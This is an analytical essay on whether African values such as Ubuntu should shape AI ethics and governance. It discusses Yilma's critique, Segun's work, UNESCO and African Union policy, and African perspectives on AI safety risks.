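This warning matters to anyone trying to build African values into AI. According to *Insidious by Design* (2026), language models write stories that define African characters by family sacrifice and communal duty, and white characters by individual projects and careers. The study attributes this to a Western individualist view of African social life. A developer who simply told a model that Africans are communal could make the stereotype worse.

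### Yilma's case against Ubuntu

Yilma agrees that AI ethics neglects African values but doubts that Ubuntu can remedy this, for three reasons.

He finds Ubuntu's principles unclear. Some scholars list solidarity, harmony, hospitality and consensus, but each of these is vague. In a 2021 resolution, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights listed "communitarian ethos" as a separate value beside Ubuntu, although Ubuntu is already communitarian. The concept has also changed over time. Its popular summary, that a person is a person through others, emerged only in the early 1990s.

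Partly for this reason, Ubuntu does not yet guide design. Yilma accepts that engineers can build values into technology, but only if they know what the values require. A developer who learns that people depend on one another still doesn't know what to change in the software.

Yilma also argues that Ubuntu is not pan-African. Its advocates associate it mainly with southern Africa, and he questions its influence even there. South Africa's interim constitution mentioned Ubuntu but the current one does not, and he cites research finding that Ubuntu played no significant role in the country's truth and reconciliation process. He also mentions xenophobic attacks on African migrants, but these attacks are poor evidence against Ubuntu as an ethic, because people violate moral principles they sincerely hold.

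Yilma then looked for African values in the five national AI strategies that African countries had published in English:

- **Mauritius (2018)** concentrated on economic benefits, and its authors used mainly Western policies as benchmarks.
- **Egypt (2019)** included no ethical framework. A charter added in 2023 has five principles common in Western guidelines.
- **Ghana (2022)** planned to review and distribute international guidance instead of writing its own principles.
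- **Benin (2023)** listed "people, the planet, prosperity, peace" and solidarity among the concepts that should guide AI. Yilma considers this an indirect reflection of Ubuntu, which the strategy doesn't mention.
- **Rwanda (2023)** promised practical ethical guidelines but did not mention Ubuntu or other indigenous ethics.

Even the Benin result is doubtful, because Benin's officials may have borrowed the wording from international documents, as officials elsewhere did. People, planet, prosperity and peace are four of the five themes of the United Nations' 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development, and much of the rest of the list resembles the principles that Jobin and colleagues found in guidelines from richer countries.

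But the strategies are weak evidence of what Africans value. Technology ministries led the drafting in Benin, Ghana and Rwanda, and Yilma suggests teams with ethicists might have paid more attention to ethics. He also cites scholarship that finds Ubuntu or similar ideas in all three countries, which suggests these ideas extend beyond southern Africa. The African Union's 2024 strategy names Ubuntu, though Yilma considers the mention too casual to matter much.

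His definition of African ethics also makes the test very hard to pass, because it includes only values unique to African communities. Solidarity and freedom from domination don't qualify, since other people hold them too. Few Western values would pass an equivalent test. Metz's definition is more useful here, because what matters for AI is whether a value is important to the people affected.

### Attempts to make African values specific

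Authors continue to rely on Ubuntu. *Towards an Ethical AI Curriculum* (2026), a proposal for African schools, describes it as both a complement and a corrective to Western-centred AI ethics. Barrett and colleagues analysed 50 documents on African philosophy, technology and ethics, and derived six major principles and 19 minor ones, each with a suggested practice or policy. Besides Ubuntu, they discuss ideas such as the Yoruba *iwa* (moral character) and the Swahili *ujamaa* (familyhood).

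Some of their suggestions are concrete enough to answer part of Yilma's complaint about design. For example, they propose data trusts and community data management to protect people's control over their data. They also recommend repairing harm by giving affected communities power in a reconciliation process and holding those responsible to account. Engineers and regulators would still have to work out the details. The principles can also conflict, since open data ecosystems may weaken a community's control over its knowledge.

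Barrett and colleagues compared their African framework with seven others, including feminist, Indigenous and Muslim ones. None of the seven covered more than 68% of the African framework's 19 minor principles, and none discussed remote and rural communities. This shows a difference in emphasis, but not that the African framework is more complete, because the first author coded the other frameworks against the African list, and any framework is likely to look incomplete by another's list. The team also says that its review was not systematic and that African practitioners have yet to evaluate the result.

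Appeals to community can hide the problems women face within it. Afro-feminist authors in the collection argue that patriarchy, race, sexuality and global imperialism combine to shape African women's lives. They conclude that designers should not treat women as a single group or assume that a community's leaders represent them. In the cancer example, this is a reason to ask the patient privately before bringing in her family.

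### How far the objection reaches Segun

Yilma's criticism applies best to people who present Ubuntu as a ready-made framework for the whole continent. Much of it concerns the popular summary of Ubuntu. Metz's principle is considerably clearer than that summary and, as the consent example shows, can guide design, though it doesn't settle every conflict. Autonomy is also abstract, and it became useful in medicine after people worked out rules for consent, competence and confidentiality. People have done much less of this work for relational ethics, at least for AI.

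The criticism partly applies to Segun's 2024 paper. Segun identifies values he thinks AI should respect, but leaves how to build them into systems to future research. He also relies heavily on Metz and on southern African writers for values he attributes to most of sub-Saharan Africa.

The dispute over Ubuntu does little to weaken Segun's 2021 argument. He cites a book on Ubuntu, but none of his four steps depends on Ubuntu or requires Africans to share one ethic. If African values are still too vague to guide engineers, that is a reason for more philosophers to work on them, and Yilma himself calls for such work. But Segun can't assume that a finished African alternative already exists and only needs to be included in AI ethics.

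## Inclusion in AI governance and AI safety since the paper

Segun's article was about scholarship, but governments and international bodies face the same demand for wider engagement. They can respond by including Africans in drafting rules, by writing an African value into the text, or by giving African countries power over how companies deploy AI there. One of these doesn't guarantee another, since African drafters may not get the text changed, and a changed text may have no effect in practice. No source shows that Segun's article influenced any of these bodies, and one had begun work before he published it.

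### UNESCO's recommendation

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, set up a group of 24 experts in March 2020 to draft worldwide guidance on AI ethics. According to Yilma, six of them came from Africa. That is a quarter of the group, more than Africa's share of the world's population. Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, Segun's co-editor, was a member. But UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* dates from September 2020, two months before Segun's article appeared online.

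Governments negotiated UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (published in 2022) in April and June 2021, and the member states adopted it that November. Representatives of 102 member states took part in the negotiations, according to UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021), while the United States, which was not a member at the time, could only observe. In the preamble, the members acknowledged that low- and middle-income countries "have been underrepresented in the AI ethics debate", and that this risked neglecting local knowledge and value systems. Segun begins his argument in a similar way, but he divides the world by intellectual tradition rather than by income.

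Paragraphs 22 to 24, on "peaceful, just and interconnected societies", contain the value associated with Ubuntu. Yilma quotes Ruttkamp-Bloem as explaining that the drafters added this clause to incorporate Ubuntu, Buddhism and Taoism, though the clause names none of them. According to paragraph 23, every human belongs to a greater whole that thrives when all its parts can thrive, and living together requires an "uncalculated bond of solidarity".

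Most of the practical content is in paragraph 24, under which AI should not segregate people, treat them as objects, undermine their freedom and autonomous decision-making, or turn groups against each other. A social media feed that spreads ethnic hatred because angry posts keep people online would conflict with this. The paragraph doesn't require a clinic to get a village's consent before releasing health data, or require a family's involvement in a medical decision. A hospital could cite paragraph 23 to justify including a patient's relatives in the discussion and paragraph 24 to justify leaving the choice to her alone.

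When values conflict, UNESCO's recommendation gives priority to human rights, and it defines dignity as the equal worth of each individual. Interconnectedness therefore adds to a framework of individual rights without replacing it. Metz might accept this, since his relational theory also gives individuals rights. Yilma is more critical, arguing that UNESCO stated the idea of interconnectedness without context and co-opted an ethic whose influence in Africa is doubtful.

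Van Norren, who used to coordinate UNESCO affairs for the Netherlands, doubts how much the consultation achieved. In *The ethics of artificial intelligence, UNESCO and the African Ubuntu perspective*, she writes that the expert input relied largely on Western "universal" principles, and that consulting Africans doesn't automatically mean consulting African philosophers or sages, because many Africans have had a Westernised education. This is a good reason not to treat six seats as proof that African ethics shaped the text. But people with a Westernised education can still know African philosophy, and the clause on interconnectedness is some evidence that the drafters looked beyond Western sources.

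The recommendation gives African countries little power over deployment. States apply it voluntarily. It assigns the most technologically advanced countries a "responsibility of solidarity" towards the least advanced, but doesn't commit them to any particular sum or technology. Yilma reports that 46 African states had endorsed it by 2023, but endorsement did not require them to change any AI systems.

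### Resolution 473 and the African Union's strategy

The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights addressed deployment more directly. In Resolution 473, its 2021 *Resolution on the need to undertake a Study*, it urged states to make sure that imported AI fits African needs. It also urged them to take African values seriously when writing rules for AI, to address "the global epistemic injustice that currently exists". The Commission adopted this wording three months after Segun's article appeared online. The wording matches his charge, but the Commission doesn't cite him, and Chimakonam had applied the concept of epistemic injustice to African philosophy four years earlier.

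A government could act on the clause about imports by refusing to buy a diagnostic system that nobody has tested on local patients. But the Commission can only urge states to do this, and a health ministry without the staff to test such a system would struggle to follow the advice.

The Commission also promised a study that would lead to guidelines. It released a draft in April 2025, according to ICNL's *Comments on ACHPR Study of Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies in Africa*. Yilma complains that the draft left African states and other stakeholders to identify the values AI should incorporate, which was much of the work he had hoped the Commission would do. The ACHPR's *Final Communiqué of the 85th Ordinary Session* (2025), issued more than four years after the promise, does not list the study among the documents adopted or launched.

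In July 2024 the African Union's Executive Council adopted the *Continental AI Strategy* (2024), with technical support from UNESCO. CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Kenya, describes it as building on Resolution 473. One aim of the strategy is to produce ethics guidelines by 2030 that "respect" values such as Ubuntu. Yilma objects that respecting a value may mean only avoiding damage to it, in which case African values would be protected from AI but would not be a source of rules for it. The objection depends heavily on one verb, since anyone writing guidelines that respect Ubuntu must decide what Ubuntu requires, though the African Union has left that decision for later.

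An expert panel advising the African Union recommended both defining African AI ethics and writing UNESCO's recommendation into national law. Yilma thinks these proposals contradict each other, but a state could treat UNESCO's text as a minimum and add to it.

In late 2026, implementation of the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* is at an early stage. It is due to run from 2025 to 2030, according to the OECD's entry on the strategy (2026). According to *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026), a study of official documents and speeches, the great majority of African states have no national AI strategy or governing framework.

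### African members of the United Nations panel

Participation has advanced faster at the United Nations. The General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, as Minkara reports, and appointed its 40 members to three-year terms in February 2026. The United States asked for a recorded vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* lists experts from Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Uganda, so Africans hold at least a tenth of the seats.

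The panel assesses evidence but doesn't make rules. Its annual reports synthesise existing research and inform the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance. If research on AI's risks is as concentrated in Europe and North America as research on AI ethics, the African members will be reviewing studies that mostly come from elsewhere. They can point out what is missing, but someone has to fund the research to fill those gaps. Three panel members are research partners of AI4D, a programme of the British government and the Canadian funder IDRC. It also funded Segun's main paper on AI safety, so African work in this area still depends partly on foreign donors.

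### Segun's move into AI safety

The Global Center on AI Governance now lists AI safety first among Segun's research interests. At a University of Cape Town webinar in June 2025, he distinguished AI safety from AI ethics. According to the summary in EthicsLab's *AI Safety in Africa* (2025), safety is about whether a system behaves reliably and avoids unintended harm, while ethics is about whether the system and the society around it are just and inclusive.

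The distinction matters for police cameras, for example. Ugandan police said facial recognition had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects, while activists feared that the government would use it against opponents. More accurate cameras would be safer in Segun's sense, because the police would arrest fewer people by mistake, but the cameras would also be more dangerous to protesters.

But in practice Segun uses "safety" much more broadly. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) includes ethical, socioeconomic and environmental harms alongside technical and existential ones. At the webinar, Jantina De Vries asked whether ethics loses its critical edge when it is treated as part of safety. People might treat political problems as technical ones, or assume that preventing harm is enough to produce justice. Her worry is reasonable, because an institute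 that is good at testing models has no special authority to decide whether the police should have cameras. The broad definition may still be useful politically, because governments have created AI safety institutes and held AI safety summits since 2023.

Segun and colleagues sort the risks into three categories, which they take from the *International AI Safety Report 2025*:

- Malicious use includes surveillance, scams and election interference. For example, OpenAI banned accounts belonging to a self-described youth organisation that used ChatGPT to write comments during Ghana's presidential election. The paper also puts dependence on American and Chinese technology companies in this category.
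- Malfunction includes errors by models trained mainly on European and American data, and power cuts that interrupt AI systems while they are helping to diagnose patients.
- Systemic risks include the loss of outsourced office work, in a country like Kenya with almost two million digital workers, as well as demand for scarce water and growing piles of electronic waste.

The evidence for these risks is uneven. The paper cites attacks on health workers during Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of Congo, but identifies no role for AI in the misinformation behind them. Its definition of safety covers only frontier models, the most advanced AI systems, yet many of its examples, such as police cameras, don't require a frontier model. Under a heading that mentions "loss of control", the paper discusses autonomous weapons, mercenaries and terrorists, but not AI systems that escape human control.

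The paper finds African governments poorly prepared. Of 41 countries assessed, only 11 (26.8%) showed any activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. The data end in November 2023, so they exclude later work such as South Africa's 2024 policy framework. However, the standard for evidence was low. Kenya was the only country with evidence in all three areas examined (government frameworks, government actions and non-state initiatives), and its evidence included a statement that a future plan should make AI safe. Kenya is also the only African member of the international network of AI safety institutes, though it has no institute of its own.

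The African Union's strategy calls for technical safety standards, an annual conference on AI safety and a group of experts on AI and peace, which the Union has since appointed. Segun and colleagues want more technical measures, such as tools for detecting misinformation. They propose a five-point plan:

1. Base AI governance on human rights, with strong laws against misuse and a role for affected communities in decisions.
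2. Create an African AI Safety Institute to test local models, study regional risks and obtain enough computing power to evaluate frontier models. Africa has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers.
3. Teach people about AI and its risks through online courses, school lessons and public campaigns.
4. Build an early-warning system for deepfakes and coordinated disinformation, with benchmarks in at least 25 African languages.
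5. Hold an annual African Union forum for at least ten years, to report on incidents, draft model regulations and negotiate jointly with technology companies.

Joint negotiation would do the most to give African countries power over how AI is deployed. A company can ignore one small market more easily than 55 states acting together.

The early-warning system is riskier because software that monitors social media, messaging services and radio would be very useful to a government looking for critics. Segun and colleagues criticise the Nigerian government for seeking access to Twitter's systems to delete posts, yet they expect the authorities to act on the system's warnings. The human rights laws in the first point would have to be in force before anyone used it.

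At the webinar, Segun's fifth proposal was better enforcement rather than a forum. He warned that laws without enforcement can give an illusion of protection. Enforcement seems more urgent than a forum, because 36 African countries already have data protection laws and, according to the paper, many struggle to enforce them.

### What African governments emphasise

Iluobe and Selvan read the AI strategies of the African Union and 13 countries, along with 35 speeches, press releases and statements from the Union and ten African governments, dated 2023 to 2026. They rated how strongly each text emphasised development and safety. All the strategies scored high on development, but only Nigeria's and Morocco's scored high on safety, and six scored low.

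Governments that discussed safety mostly meant what Iluobe and Selvan call proximate risks, such as disinformation, biased algorithms and cybercrime. These governments said little about structural risks, which include the concentration of power in a few companies or states, the weakening of democratic oversight, and advanced systems that pursue goals harmful to people. Iluobe and Selvan think this is partly because proximate risks have identifiable victims and fit existing laws. They argue that safety can't wait until poor countries' urgent needs are met, because some harms have already occurred and contracts and infrastructure chosen now will be hard to replace.

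The study is good evidence that these governments talk more about AI's benefits than its dangers. It includes no governments from other continents, so it doesn't show that they are unusual, and Iluobe and Selvan say that Africa is not unique in this. The ratings also depend on the judgement of the researchers, who conclude that structural risks seemingly receive "no attention at all" but also report that Kenya's strategy discusses data colonialism and the power of technology platforms, which are partly about concentrated power.

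Iluobe and Selvan rate attention to safety as low in Benin's AI strategy, in which Yilma saw a trace of Ubuntu. This is only one country, but it suggests that a government can include communal values in its strategy without paying much attention to the risks AI poses to communities.

### Local risks and common rules

Wider representation probably changes which risks receive attention. Segun and colleagues used an international report's categories, but the risks they listed concerned outsourcing jobs, power cuts and hate speech in languages that few companies monitor, such as Oromo. These concerns arise from people's circumstances more than from their moral traditions. People who live with frequent power cuts are more likely to think of that risk, though someone in Canada could have drawn up the same list.

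There is also a technical reason for wider participation, which would hold even if everyone shared the same values. Iluobe and Selvan cite research finding that safety tests designed elsewhere don't transfer reliably to African settings, where infrastructure, languages and state capacity differ.

Giving seats to African states may put different risks on the agenda than giving them to African researchers or activists. Ministers in Iluobe and Selvan's sample spoke mainly about growth, and a government that watches its opponents is unlikely to raise surveillance as a risk.

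Some severe risks require common rules regardless of local values. If a company in one country loses control of a powerful AI system, strict laws in another may not protect the people there. Iluobe and Selvan argue that no country can handle such risks alone. Losing control of such a system would also be bad by the standards of almost every moral tradition. A Kantian, a utilitarian and a defender of Ubuntu could therefore support the same rule for different reasons, without settling the dispute between relativism and universalism.

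African institutions have themselves asked for common rules. In Resolution 473, the ACHPR said that AI with far-reaching consequences for humans must remain under meaningful human control, and that this should become a human rights principle. It quoted a 2018 statement in which African states called it "inhumane, abhorrent, repugnant" for humans to give up control to machines. According to the African Union, one speaker at a 2024 meeting of its ministers asked that work on the alignment problem take account of Africa's needs. The alignment problem is how to make AI systems reliably follow human intentions and values. UNESCO's members agreed that nobody should use AI for mass surveillance or social scoring, and that as a rule AI should not make life-and-death decisions. Activists in Uganda or Zimbabwe may have more to gain from a worldwide limit on surveillance than from deference to local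 authorities.

But people who agree about a danger may still disagree about how to regulate it. Segun and colleagues warn that terrorist groups use open-source AI tools, which anyone can download and modify, to make propaganda. They also say that African developers can adapt open models to local data, making them more accurate and less biased. A worldwide ban on releasing capable open models might hinder the terrorists, but it would deprive these developers of tools they can't afford to build themselves. Companies that own frontier models would lose much less. African negotiators would therefore need a say in the rules even if everyone agreed on the danger.
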